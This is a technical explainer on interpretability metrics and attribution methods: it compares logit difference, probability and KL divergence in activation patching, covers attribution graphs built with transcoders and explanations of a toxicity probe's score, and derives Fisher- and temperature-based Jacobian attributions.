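When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John", probability detected only one of the two negative name movers, while the logit difference and the KL divergence detected both. In every other group of heads, probability and the logit difference detected the same number. All three measures missed at least two of the three ordinary name movers, which showed up only when the researchers changed the first two names instead. The table gives the number of negative name movers each measure detected.

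| Change to the prompt | Probability | Logit difference | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second "John" replaced by "Mary" | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Noise added to the second "John" | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| First "John" and "Mary" replaced by unrelated names | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Noise added to the first "John" and "Mary" | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The head that went undetected when using probability in the first row is number 10 in layer 11, written 11.10. In the corrupted run, "Mary" had an average probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. The mean effect of all heads was 0.003 with a standard deviation of 0.015, so a harmful head had to lower the probability by 0.027 to count as detected. Head 11.10 lowered it by 0.022, which was roughly three quarters of the remaining probability but not enough to reach the threshold.

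The same change in a logit can have very different effects on the probability, depending on where it starts:

| Probability before the patch | Effect of raising the logit by 1 | Effect of lowering the logit by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | +0.0009 | −0.0003 |
| 0.03 | +0.048 | −0.019 |
| 0.13 | +0.159 | −0.078 |
| 0.5 | +0.231 | −0.231 |

With noise on the second "John", the probability of "Mary" started at 0.13, which was high enough for this measure to detect both negative heads. Zhang and Nanda also tried a more thorough corruption that replaced all three names with unrelated ones, as in "Alice and Bob ... Carol". The probability of "Mary" fell to 0.0005, and using it as the measure detected neither negative head, but the logit difference still worked.

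This problem probably depends on the direction of patching. "Mary" has a probability of 0.48 in the clean run, so corrupting a negative head there could raise that probability considerably. Zhang and Nanda left the comparison between the two directions to later work.

The KL divergence has no such floor, yet it missed both negative heads in the last two rows, and Zhang and Nanda don't explain why. It did better than the logit difference on another task, in which GPT-2 small had to complete sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1745 to 17" with a later year. The logit difference here was the sum of the logits for later years minus the sum for earlier ones. With token replacement, only the KL divergence detected a harmful head, 10.7, which is also one of the two negative name movers. The logit difference is therefore the most dependable of the three measures on the names task, but these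 results don't show that it reliably detects harmful heads on every task.

Another problem is that dividing by a tiny probability can exaggerate the differences between layers. Earlier work on arithmetic in GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, divided the change in the right answer's probability by that probability in the corrupted run. Zhang and Nanda reproduced the very sharp peak this measure gave at certain layers, and found that the small denominator was making the peak sharper.

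### From 99% to 99.9999%

Probability also changes very little near its upper limit, the saturation already familiar from image classifiers. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Forbidden Facts*, give the example of a token whose probability rises from 99% to 99.9999%. This is a gain of less than one percentage point. But if all other logits stay the same, the token's logit has to rise by about 9.2:

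log(0.999999 / 0.000001) − log(0.99 / 0.01) ≈ 13.82 − 4.60 = 9.22

The log-probability rises by only 0.01, although it reflects large changes near zero, such as a fall from 1% to 0.0001%. The log-odds reflect both kinds of change, because raising one logit by c, with the others fixed, raises that token's log-odds by exactly c.

Wang and colleagues needed such a measure to study suppression. They told Llama-2 chat models to complete a fact truthfully but banned one word, for example "California" after "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of". Banning the right answer lowered its odds more than a thousandfold on average, compared with banning a wrong one.

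To find which parts of the smallest model suppressed the right answer when the prompt banned it, the researchers split the model's final activations into 1,057 contributions from attention heads, MLP blocks and the initial embedding. They started from a prompt that banned a wrong answer, replaced one contribution at a time with its value from the prompt that banned the right answer, and recorded the change in the right answer's log-odds. Replacing the 35 most important contributions together suppressed the answer as strongly as replacing all 1,057. The combined effect of replacing a small set was close to the sum of the individual effects, but for larger sets it exceeded the sum.

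Unlike the logit difference, however, the log-odds would still give credit to a head that raised all names.

### Where does GPT-2 XL recall a fact?

The measure can also affect where a process seems to take place. Earlier researchers proposed that GPT-2 XL recalls facts mainly in its early and middle MLP blocks, at the last token of the subject. They had corrupted prompts with noise and measured effects as changes in probability. Zhang and Nanda repeated the test with 145 pairs of prompts, restoring five neighboring MLP layers at a time. They summed the effects over all layers and divided the total for the subject's last token by the total for its middle tokens.

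| Corruption | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Token replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

The last token matters over four times as much as the middle tokens when the corruption is token replacement and the effect is measured by probability. It matters only slightly more when the effect is measured by logit difference, and less than the middle tokens when the corruption is noise under that same measure.

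Probability can exaggerate the largest effects and nearly hide moderate ones, as a rough calculation shows. On these prompts, the average logit difference was 6.85 in the clean runs and −6.85 in the corrupted runs, because each prompt in a pair served as both the clean and the corrupted one. If only the two answers competed for probability, a patch that restored a quarter of the logit difference would raise the right answer's probability from 0.001 to 0.03, and one that restored half would raise it to 0.5. The second effect is twice the first by logit difference but about 16 times the first by probability.

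The last token still has a substantial effect by either measure, so the results don't disprove the claim about it. But they suggest that the original evidence made recall look more concentrated than it was. Restoring several layers together also makes recall look more concentrated, because it usually produced a peak at least 20% higher than the sum of the single-layer effects.

### Which measure Heimersheim and Nanda recommend

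In their 2024 guide, Heimersheim and Nanda suggest computing several measures for every patch, since this takes little extra compute once the model has run. When the measures disagree, they trust the logit difference most. It cancels what the two answers have in common, and it suits the structure of a transformer. Each component adds its output to a running total, and the logits are a nearly linear function of that total. A component can therefore easily add 2 to a logit, but whether this raises the probability by 1 percentage point or 40 depends on the rest of the model.

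The measures behave differently in GPT-2 medium on the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". The logit difference rises gradually over the layers. The rank of the right answer jumps at around layer 15 and barely changes elsewhere. The probability of the right answer jumps at around layer 17 and soon saturates, although the logit difference rises only modestly there.

The logit difference can also be misleading. The corrupted model usually favors the wrong answer strongly, so any damage that makes its output less decisive improves the difference. If a patch damaged the model so badly that every token had the same logit, the logit difference would be zero. With clean and corrupted values of 6.85 and −6.85, the normalized score would then be 0.5, as if the patch had restored half of the behavior. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend also checking the two answers separately,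 which would expose such a case.

They prefer other measures for some purposes:

- The KL divergence suits questions about the model's whole output. It also penalizes any departure from the original behavior, including improvements. This helps when testing whether a set of components accounts for a behavior, because a set with half of the helpful heads and none of the harmful ones can match the full model's logit difference. The cost is that it also tracks variation unrelated to the task.
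- Accuracy can be appropriate for confirming a proposed mechanism, since whether the model gets the answer right may be all that matters. It is a poor guide when looking for the mechanism, because a component can contribute a lot without changing the top answer.
- An internal activation, such as the attention that a name mover pays to "Mary", can be the target when the question is what controls that component.

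They also consider log-probability a generally good measure, except that it saturates. A single logit has an arbitrary baseline, but they find it tends to work in practice, especially if the logits have a mean of zero.

The choice of measure matters most in exploratory work, where researchers rank hundreds of components by partial effects. If a proposed mechanism is right, all reasonable measures should support it.

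### What probabilities add

Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, make a case for reporting probabilities as well. They studied how models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families answer multiple-choice questions. In their version of patching, both prompts contain the same question but list the right option under different letters, so the model should answer "A" in one run and "B" in the other. In an Olmo model with 32 layers, copying the hidden state after layer 24 switched the predicted letter, but copying it after an earlier layer didn't.

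Wiegreffe and colleagues agree that logits are better for detecting components that lower an answer's score, since both average and below-average logits can turn into probabilities near zero. But they see three advantages in probabilities. Probabilities help show how an answer ranks among all tokens, which determines what the model writes. They have the same scale in every model, whereas the typical size of logits varies between models. They also distinguish a rise in the answer's score from a rise in every token's score.

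The first point matters most for the logit difference, which can be large even when some other token scores far above both answers, as with "is" and "are". Wiegreffe and colleagues saw a mild form of this when they labeled the options with unusual letters such as Q, Z, R and X. Some models at first gave high scores to A, B, C and D, and switched to the letters in the prompt only in later layers. The difference between the scores of Q and Z would not have revealed this.

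The other two advantages are less specific to probabilities. A normalized logit difference is also comparable across models, and the subtraction removes any rise common to the whole vocabulary. Wiegreffe and colleagues report both logits and probabilities, which seems sensible because each provides information that the other can't.

### Logit difference as a training target

*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) uses these quantities to train an attribution method that learns a score for every component of a model. At each training step, the method draws a random number k, lets roughly the k highest-scoring components work normally, and moves the others towards their activations on a counterfactual prompt. It then adjusts the scores to improve a chosen target. Because k keeps changing, the method produces a single ranking that should work for circuits of any size.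 It took first place on a public benchmark for locating circuits, with an average score of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up.

Arora and colleagues tried five training targets, including the four below, and averaged the results over ten tasks. The main score is the area under the curve of faithfulness as the circuit grows from 0.1% of the components to all of them. Faithfulness is defined as in the verb agreement study, as the share of the full model's logit difference that a circuit preserves. Compactness measures how often small circuits still rank the right answer above the alternative.

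| Training target | Area under the faithfulness curve | Compactness |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 1.67 | 0.52 |
| Log-probability of the right answer | 1.26 | 0.52 |
| Logit difference passed through a sigmoid | 1.19 | 0.53 |
| KL divergence | 0.98 | 0.52 |

They conclude that the logit difference is generally the best target. The evidence is weaker than the first column suggests, because the area is itself computed from logit differences, so a method trained on the logit difference is scored on the same quantity it was trained on. Compactness, which depends only on which answer has the higher logit, barely differs between targets. For indirect object identification, the KL divergence even had the better compactness, 0.59 against 0.56.

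A higher area isn't necessarily better either. A circuit that matched the full model's logit difference at every size would score about 1. A score of 1.67 means that the circuits often prefer the right answer more strongly than the full model does, which happens when a circuit keeps the helpful components and leaves out the harmful ones. Training on the KL divergence probably discourages this, because it penalizes overshooting. Its score of 0.98 may therefore be better for someone who wants to reproduce the model, although Arora and colleagues warn that values above and below 1 can average out.

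### What a single logit leaves out

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) explains a single logit instead of a logit difference. It starts with the target token's output weights and passes them backward through a simplified copy of the model, which gives every component a score in one pass. According to the paper, the method misses suppressing mechanisms such as the negative name movers because it stops at the logit.

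In the paper's test of indirect object identification on Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers set all heads and neurons to zero, then restored them in order of their scores. With about 0.001% of the components restored, the probability of the right name rose to more than 140% of its original value, then fell as opposing components returned. The paper attributes this partly to approximation errors and partly to using the logit of "Mary" as the target. A component can make "Mary" more likely by lowering the logits of competing tokens, and the logit of "Mary" doesn't reflect that.

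This is compatible with the good results for the logit difference because the difference includes one competitor's logit. If a head lowers the logit of "John" by 1 and leaves the logit of "Mary" unchanged, the difference rises by 1.

The paper's claim about negative name movers seems too broad, however. If such a head lowers the logit of "Mary", explaining that logit alone should give the head negative credit and miss only its effects on other names. In a separate check on 1,024 attention heads, the method's scores had the same sign as the activation patching results for every head with a clear causal effect, so the method can evidently identify at least some harmful heads.

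The paper suggests ways to include suppression, such as finding a usable approximation for the final softmax. For a task with two candidate answers, a simpler solution may be to start the backward pass from the output weights of "Mary" minus those of "John". The backward pass is linear in its starting vector when the activations are held fixed, so this would explain the logit difference in the same single pass. It would still give no credit to a head that suppresses a third candidate, such as another name or "the". Crediting that head would require a target that depends on all the tokens, such as the log-odds.

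## Explaining what a toxicity probe reads inside the network

Most of the targets so far come from a model's output, but a model can detect something that never appears in its output. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye et al., 2026) gives the example of a harassment report that quotes an insult and continues with "The platform". The model may well predict "removed" as the next word. Explaining that logit shows why "removed" fits, but not necessarily how the model detected the insult. To explain the detection, we need a number inside the network that measures it.

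### One neuron, or one head's attention

The simplest internal target is the activation of a single neuron. In the attribution library Captum, the user picks a layer and a neuron and gets the derivative of that neuron's activation with respect to each input. Captum's *Neuron Attribution* page also covers Integrated Gradients for neurons, which applies the ordinary method to the neuron's activation instead of the network's output. The target can also be the sum of several neurons' activations, or any other function that turns a layer's activations into one number.

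Captum's neuron conductance is similar, but its target is an output, such as a class score, and the neuron only determines which part of the credit to report. If a neuron responds to wheels but has no effect on the class score, the wheels get credit when the neuron's activation is the target but none under conductance.

An explanation of a neuron helps only if the neuron's activation means something. One well-known neuron in an image classifier was active for both cat faces and car fronts. Cases like this led many researchers to study learned features instead of neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that they misread this evidence. The last layer of InceptionV1, an early image classifier, had almost no interpretable neurons, but according to Cammarata, ordinary improvements to the architecture make 99–100% of them easy to interpret. Cammarata's broader working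 hypothesis is that most neurons in current models are understandable.

Another internal target is the attention that a head pays to one token. An attention head first gives each position a score and then converts the scores to weights with softmax. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explain the score before softmax. In a standard attention layer it is

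score = x_qᵀ W x_k

where x_q is the hidden state at the position that attends, x_k is the hidden state at the position it may attend to, and W is a matrix of weights. If each hidden state is a sum of features, with x_q = Σᵢ aᵢuᵢ and x_k = Σⱼ bⱼvⱼ, the score becomes

Σᵢⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (uᵢᵀ W vⱼ)

plus terms for biases and for anything the features fail to capture. All these terms add up to the score exactly. Credit goes to pairs of features, one from each position, because the score multiplies the two hidden states together.

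Kamath and colleagues used this to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku continues "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The heads that attend from the second "Aunt" to "Sally" seemed to match both names in general and names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers kept these heads from matching the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", the model stopped repeating the name and predicted generic names for aunts.

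The method explains an attention score, not the resulting attention weight, which also depends on the scores of all other positions. A logit differs from a probability in the same way. To find out why a head didn't attend elsewhere, a researcher has to look through the scores for the other positions by hand.

### Transcoders and attribution graphs

An explanation that traces a target back through several layers has to pass through the MLP blocks, which are nonlinear and have thousands of neurons. A transcoder makes this easier. It is a substitute for an MLP block, trained to produce the block's output from the block's input, using a large number of features of which only a few are active at a time:

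fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

MLP(x) ≈ Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ + b

The encoder vector eᵢ determines what feature i responds to, and the decoder vector dᵢ determines what the feature adds to the hidden state. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature can also contribute to the outputs of later MLP blocks, so it doesn't have to be duplicated in every layer.

*Circuit Tracing* (2025), by researchers at Anthropic, introduced attribution graphs based on these features. The method works on one prompt at a time:

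1. Run the model and save its attention weights, normalization factors and feature activations.
2. Replace the MLP blocks with transcoders, and add back whatever the transcoders get wrong as fixed error terms.
3. Hold the saved attention weights and normalization factors constant, so that each feature affects later ones linearly.
4. Choose a target, which becomes the root of the graph, and compute how much each earlier feature contributes to it. Then do the same for the features that contributed.
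5. Remove the features and edges with little influence on the root.

The contribution of feature i to a target is its activation multiplied by a fixed weight:

A = fᵢ × (dᵢᵀ J g)

Here J describes how the frozen model carries a change forward from the feature to the target, and g is the direction that the target measures. This direction is the encoder vector if the target is another feature, or the token's row of output weights if the target is a token's logit. With a cross-layer transcoder, we sum this product over all the layers the feature contributes to.

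When the root is a feature, we can explain either its activation or its pre-activation, the value before ReLU. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026), which traces features in an image generator, uses the pre-activation. The pre-activation is an exact sum of contributions and a constant, and it remains informative when the feature is off. For example, take a feature ReLU(2u − v − 3) with u = v = 1. Its activation and derivatives are all 0, so neither input gets credit. Its pre-activation is −2, with 2 from u, −1 from v and −3 from the constant, which shows what keeps the feature off.

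A graph that holds attention constant doesn't show why the model attended to a particular word. In the graph for the "Aunt Sally" prompt, a strong edge leads directly from "Sally" in the text to the logit of "Sally". Kamath and colleagues point out that this edge explains very little, because what needs explaining is why the model attended to "Sally". They say this omission makes the graph useless for many prompts.

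### Replacing the logit with a probe score

A linear probe also measures a direction. Palit and colleagues compute the direction for toxicity by subtracting the model's average hidden state over non-toxic texts from its average over toxic ones, and then scaling the difference to length one. Calling this direction θ, the probe score at layer L is

S = θ · x_L

A token's logit has the same form as the probe score, with the token's output weights in place of θ and the final hidden state in place of x_L. We can therefore explain the probe score with the same procedure, using θ as g in the formula above and starting the backward pass at layer L.

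Suppose a feature for insults has an activation of 5, and its decoder vector, carried forward to the target, has a dot product of 4 with the toxicity direction and 0.1 with the output weights of "removed". The feature adds 20 to the probe score but only 0.5 to the logit of "removed". It would be prominent in the graph for the probe score, but pruning might remove it from the graph for the logit.

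Palit and colleagues built their graphs with *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library. By default, it traces back from the most likely next tokens, taking enough to cover 95% of the probability, up to a maximum of ten. Version 0.4.0 of Decode Research's *circuit-tracer*, released in February 2026, also lets users trace back from any token they choose or any vector the size of the model's hidden state. One example in the release notes is the difference between two tokens' output weights, which makes the logit difference the root. The notes don't mention choosing a layer, which a probe in the middle of the network also requires.

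Probe directions can also be targets when credit goes to training examples instead of features, as in *Concept Influence*.

### Four probes in two models

In August 2026, Palit and colleagues introduced this approach as Concept-Targeted Attribution and applied it to Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, and Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16. They trained probes for four concepts, each on a balanced set of 10,000 examples with a fifth held out for testing:

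- Toxicity: toxic sentences against inoffensive rewrites of the same sentences.
- Sentiment: positive against negative film reviews.
- Reasoning: questions that require combining several facts against questions about a single fact.
- Truthfulness: true against false statements, including statements about cities and translations from Spanish.

A late layer may just carry forward what an earlier layer computed. Each root was therefore placed at the layer where the average score of the positive examples rose most steeply, among layers where the probe was close to its best accuracy. In Gemma, this was layer 22 for toxicity, 21 for sentiment, 15 for reasoning and 14 for truthfulness.

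For 50 prompts per concept, they built one graph from the probe score and one from the logit of the next token. In each graph they kept the features that together explained 80% of the effect on the target. They then removed, in turn, the features found only in the probe graph, those found only in the logit graph, and those found in both. The table shows the average probe score in Gemma after each removal and the percentage of prompts for which the model's top next token changed.

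| Concept | Nothing removed | Probe-only removed | Logit-only removed | Shared removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 102.5 | 41.3 (0%) | 101.8 (100%) | 36.5 (38%) |
| Sentiment | 28.3 | −12.1 (0%) | 28.7 (100%) | 0.6 (30%) |
| Reasoning | −21.4 | −16.4 (0%) | −20.9 (92%) | −11.2 (17%) |
| Truthfulness | 41.9 | 29.8 (25%) | 41.8 (100%) | 2.9 (67%) |

Removing about 190 probe-only features cut the toxicity score by 60% and never changed the next token. Removing about 347 logit-only features changed the token every time and barely affected the score. The reasoning score is negative on all the test prompts, so its signal weakens as the score rises towards zero.

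The separation is much less clear for truthfulness. Removing the probe-only features lowered the score by only 29% and changed the next token for a quarter of the prompts, while removing the shared features lowered the score by 93%. Palit and colleagues suggest that checking facts relies partly on the same features as producing text.

The scores in Llama are on a much smaller scale:

| Concept | Nothing removed | Probe-only removed | Logit-only removed | Shared removed |
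|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.43 | −0.10 (0%) | 0.43 (100%) | 0.67 (78%) |
| Sentiment | −0.47 | 2.40 (0%) | −0.48 (100%) | 0.45 (25%) |
| Reasoning | 0.60 | 0.39 (0%) | 0.57 (100%) | −0.33 (58%) |
| Truthfulness | 0.11 | 0.11 (0%) | 0.09 (100%) | 0.08 (17%) |

For truthfulness, removing the probe-only features, of which there were only about 11, changed neither the score nor the token. The probe was right 55.2% of the time, barely better than guessing, so there was hardly any signal to explain and the null result is weak evidence about the method.

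Palit and colleagues seem too generous when they consider the other Llama results a clean replication. They describe the sentiment score as rising towards zero, but it rose well past zero, from −0.47 to 2.40. Removing the shared features also raised the toxicity score, although one would expect removing features that support the probe to lower it.

They also tried to predict a probe's accuracy from 35 measures of its graphs' shape, such as density and how concentrated the influence is. In Gemma, the predicted and actual accuracies had a rank correlation of 0.91 across concepts and layers. Some of this success is probably interpolation, because the test set could include layer 12 of a concept while the training set included layers 11 and 13, and graphs from neighboring layers share about 90% of their features beyond the early layers. In Llama, the rank correlation was 0.81, but it fell to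 0.34 after subtracting each concept's average accuracy, with a confidence interval that includes zero.

### Two mechanisms or two lists of features?

Palit and colleagues conclude from the removal tests that "knowing and saying" rely on distinct and separable circuits. Part of the evidence may follow from the order of the layers. A feature in layer 24 can't affect a probe score computed at layer 22, so removing the feature leaves the score unchanged regardless of how the model handles toxicity.

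Palit and colleagues write that they extracted both graphs at the probe's layer, but the logit graph seems to include features from later layers too. They don't mention excluding those features, and the sizes of the graphs suggest that they didn't. In Llama, the logit graphs have about 372 features for the toxicity prompts, where the probe is at layer 14, and about 371 for the truthfulness prompts, where it is at layer 1. If the logit graphs stopped at the probe's layer, the truthfulness graph would cover only the first two layers and would be unlikely to match the size of the toxicity graph, which would cover nearly the whole network. The truthfulness probe's own graph has only about 23 features.

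Most of the logit-only features for truthfulness in Llama therefore probably come after the probe, so the nearly unchanged score is not evidence that the mechanisms are separate. The problem should be smaller for toxicity in Gemma, since only three layers follow layer 22. But the features that determine the next token may be concentrated in the final layers, as many of the neurons for verb agreement were in Llama 3.1 8B. The features also come from cross-layer transcoders, so even one from an early layer can act mainly through its contributions to layers after the probe. A fairer test would limit the removal to logit-only features that can affect the probe.

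The layer order doesn't guarantee the opposite result, because the probe-only features come before the output and could have affected it. Yet removing them almost never changed the next token, except for truthfulness. This is better evidence, but it has two weaknesses. First, a feature counts as probe-only because it had too little influence on the logit to remain in the logit graph, so we would expect removing it to have little effect on the token. Second, the top token is a coarse measure, since its probability could fall from 0.9 to 0.5 and it would still rank first.

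The experiment also had no random control, since the row labeled "Control" in the full results is the model with nothing removed. The results therefore don't show how often the next token would change after removing 347 random features of similar strength from the same layers. If it would nearly always change, the 100% in the table shows only that the model needs many of its features.

Mazur and colleagues tested whether changing features in their image generator could overcome its tendency to give an object a particular color. In a matched comparison, changing features chosen from the attribution graph destroyed the object less often than changing the same number of features chosen because they were active at the same time as the target.

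Repeating the experiment with a random direction at layer 22 would also be a useful control. It would test whether any direction unrelated to the next token gives the same pattern. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a brain-scan study in which standard statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The paper notes that attribution, probes and even causal analyses have produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights, and it recommends testing findings against explicit alternatives.

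The overlap between the graphs is also evidence against the idea that the model recognizes toxicity with one mechanism and writes toxic text with another. In Gemma, between 46% and 60% of the features in the average probe graph also appear in the logit graph. For toxicity, removing the 166 shared features lowered the score by 66 points, more than removing the 190 probe-only features did. Still, the experiments show that the two targets give different lists of features, and that removing those features mostly has the predicted effects. This is a good reason to explain a probe score directly instead of relying on the graph for a token.

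### What the toxicity probe responds to

A graph for a probe score explains the score, whether or not the probe measures the intended concept. Palit and colleagues say that their toxicity probe can't rely on keywords, because each toxic sentence has an inoffensive version on the same topic. This pairing rules out words related to the topic, but the probe could still rely on offensive words, since making a sentence inoffensive usually means removing them.

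Their results suggest that the probe relies heavily on such words. They predicted each prompt's probe score from which transcoder features appeared in its graph, and two features from the first layer stood out. One responds to insults about mental capacity, and the other to swear words and slurs. Each appeared in about half of the prompts and shifted the predicted score by more than 17 points. The predicted and actual scores had a rank correlation above 0.66 at every layer, peaking at 0.86 at layer 10. A weaker feature in layer 5 responds to harmful contexts, so the probe may not rely on individual words alone.

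Accuracy alone would not have revealed what the probe detects. If it mostly detects offensive words, it might give a neutral report that quotes an insult as high a score as the insult itself, and miss a politely worded threat. Testing it on such texts would show how well it tracks toxicity.

The description of the feature for swear words and slurs is probably too narrow. The feature also appeared in 87 of the 100 sentiment prompts and was almost equally active for positive and negative film reviews, few of which contain slurs. For truthfulness, one of the most informative features responds to place names. The data for that probe include many statements about cities, so the probe may have learned something specific to them.

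Two details make the scores hard to interpret. Palit and colleagues measured the 90% accuracy for toxicity with a corrected version of the direction but built the graphs from the uncorrected one, so the accuracy doesn't strictly apply to the score they explain. They also report the scores without the threshold that separates toxic from non-toxic texts, so we can't tell whether even a fall as large as the one from 102.5 to 41.3 changes the probe's classification.

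### Tracing the effect of an injected vector

Researchers can also add a direction to the hidden state and trace its effects. In March 2026, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* used this method to study whether a model can notice such interference. The researchers computed steering vectors, directions that represent concepts such as "bread", and added them to the hidden state of Gemma3-27B at layer 37 of 62. They then asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. With the main prompt, the model reported one in some trials with an injection and in no trials without one.

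To find the features responsible, the researchers used the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No" as the target. They multiplied each transcoder feature's activation by its direct effect on this difference and selected the 200 features that pushed most strongly towards "No". These features, which they call gates, tend to be most active when there is no injection. Restoring the gates' normal activations during an injection reduced the detection rate from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying their activations from runs with an injection into runs without one made the model report an injected thought up to 25.1% of the time.

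The 200 features with the largest attributions towards "Yes" had no meaningful effect in the same tests. A feature can evidently have a large attribution for a logit difference without affecting the model's answer, so interventions are needed to check whether it does.

Next, they used the activation of the most important gate, a feature in layer 45, as the quantity of interest and searched earlier layers for features that suppress it. At the usual injection strength, removing all of these features roughly doubled the gate's activation, from about 1,700–2,300 to 3,800–5,950 across six concepts. Removing features with weak attributions instead left it close to its original level. This kind of control, which the toxicity study lacks, makes the claim that these particular features suppress the gate much more convincing.

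Steering attribution brings these results together by dividing the total effect of the injection among features. The chain rule offers one way to do this. If the features fⱼ of a layer carry the whole effect of an injection of strength s on a quantity q, then

q(s) − q(0) = Σⱼ ∫₀ˢ (∂q/∂fⱼ) × (dfⱼ/dα) dα

Each term resembles conductance, except that the injection strength varies instead of the position between a baseline and an input. The baseline is the same prompt without an injection, so the prompt's own contribution cancels out.

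In the resulting attributions, layer 45 was the most important MLP layer, and layers 38 and 39 also contributed. In the graph for "bread", food-related features and features unrelated to the concept both lead to features that suppress the gate. This agrees with the removal tests, although a graph for one concept is mainly an illustration. Hundreds of thousands of features suppress the gate, so a graph small enough to read leaves out most of them. Removing the highest-ranked ones reduced detection only modestly.

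### How complete these accounts are

Even useful attribution graphs leave a lot unexplained. Pruning discards some of the influence, and the error terms contain whatever the transcoders or other learned features fail to capture. For example, Kamath and colleagues studied a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II. They found features that marked "1945" as the correct answer, and changing these features changed the model's choice. But they couldn't work out how the model identified 1945 as correct, because much of the input to those features came from error terms.

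Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to fully understand models' mechanisms by breaking models down into understandable parts. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey wrote that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the past year toward work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

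Neither change makes internal targets less relevant. One of Lindsey's reasons for the new focus is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only their text may miss more. In that case, monitoring the activations directly becomes more important. If a monitor relies on a probe, someone needs to find out what the probe actually responds to, as with the toxicity probe. Explaining the probe score can help with that, and it doesn't require explaining the rest of the model.

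## Explaining a prediction's whole distribution and its confidence

Sometimes explaining a single word isn't enough. When Liu and colleagues had a Llama model translate a line of Dante's *Inferno* in which the speaker asks to be remembered to other people, the model spread its probability over several words, each suggesting a different phrasing. Explaining the logit of one of these words would show only why that phrasing fits, not why the model is unsure which word to use.

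### One formula and three directions

As before, y is the final hidden state and z = Wy are the logits. Let xₜ be the embedding of token t in the text, and let Jₜ = ∂y/∂xₜ be the Jacobian of y with respect to it. For a chosen direction v in the space of hidden states, Liu and colleagues define the token's influence as

Influenceₜ = ‖vᵀJₜ‖

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. If someone changes the embedding by a small amount ε, vᵀy changes by at most about ε times this number. One backward pass gives the influence of every token. The three Jacobian Scopes differ only in v:

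- Semantic Scope uses the target token's row of W, so vᵀy is that token's logit.
- Fisher Scope uses u₁, the direction in which a small step from y changes the output probabilities most.
- Temperature Scope uses ŷ = y/‖y‖, the hidden state scaled to length one. The influence is then the sensitivity of the length ‖y‖, which affects how sharply peaked the probabilities are.

Semantic Scope is close to the original gradient method for images. In one example, it traced the prediction "liberal" to "Columbia" and the prediction "conservative" to "the South". Unlike Semantic Scope, the other two methods don't need a target word.

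### Why distributional change needs a second derivative

The KL divergence is a natural measure of change in the whole distribution, and it is also used in patching. But its gradient at the original input is always zero, because the divergence has its minimum there, so a gradient method with this target would give every token zero credit.

Two outcomes are enough to see what happens instead. Let the first have probability p, and let d be a small shift in the difference between their logits, which changes the probability to p′. The slope of KL(p ‖ p′) with respect to d is p′ − p, which is zero at d = 0. The slope itself grows at the rate p′(1 − p′), so for small shifts

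KL ≈ p(1 − p)d²/2

For p = 0.5, a shift of 0.1 gives a divergence of 0.00125, and a shift of 0.2 gives 0.005, four times as much. At p = 0.99, the same shifts give divergences about 25 times smaller. This drop comes from the factor p(1 − p), which also makes the gradient of a probability vanish, so this target saturates too.

With a whole vocabulary, a matrix takes the place of p(1 − p). For a small change δ in the hidden state,

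KL ≈ ½ δᵀFδ, with F = Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W

Here F is the Fisher information matrix, p is the list of all token probabilities, and diag(p) is the matrix with these probabilities on its diagonal. For a change in the embedding of token t, the corresponding matrix is JₜᵀFJₜ. This is exact to second order even though it contains no second derivatives of the network, because the chain rule multiplies those derivatives by the gradient of the KL divergence, which is zero.

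The eigenvectors u₁, u₂, … of F are perpendicular directions, and each eigenvalue λᵢ measures how strongly a step along uᵢ changes the probabilities. If the embedding of token t changes by a small amount in a random direction, the average KL divergence is proportional to

Σᵢ λᵢ ‖uᵢᵀJₜ‖²

Fisher Scope keeps only the first term of this sum. It also drops λ₁, which is the same for every token in the text.

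With only two outcomes, the only direction is the difference between their rows of W, so Fisher Scope explains the logit difference. With more outcomes, it derives a contrast from the current probabilities, so the user doesn't have to choose a foil. Any offset shared by all the logits cancels, as it does in a logit difference.

The gradient is zero because the comparison is with the model's own prediction. In *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers*, Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026) made small changes to intermediate hidden states and compared two targets. For the loss on the actual next word, adding the second-order term to the first-order one improved the predicted change only slightly, if at all. For the KL divergence from the original prediction, the second-order formula predicted well once the changes were large enough to have a measurable effect. They also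 computed a score for each token that keeps all the directions of F, and used it to skip the least important updates inside a model. This did much less damage than skipping updates at random, and about as much as choosing them by attention.

### Length, temperature and entropy

The usual measure of uncertainty is the entropy of the predicted distribution, H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ. It is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely.

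To relate it to the length of y, write β = ‖y‖ and ẑ = Wŷ, so that z = βẑ. The length β acts as an inverse temperature: a larger β exaggerates the differences between logits and sharpens the distribution. Let Z = Σᵢ exp(βẑᵢ) be the denominator of softmax. Then

H = log Z − βE[ẑ]

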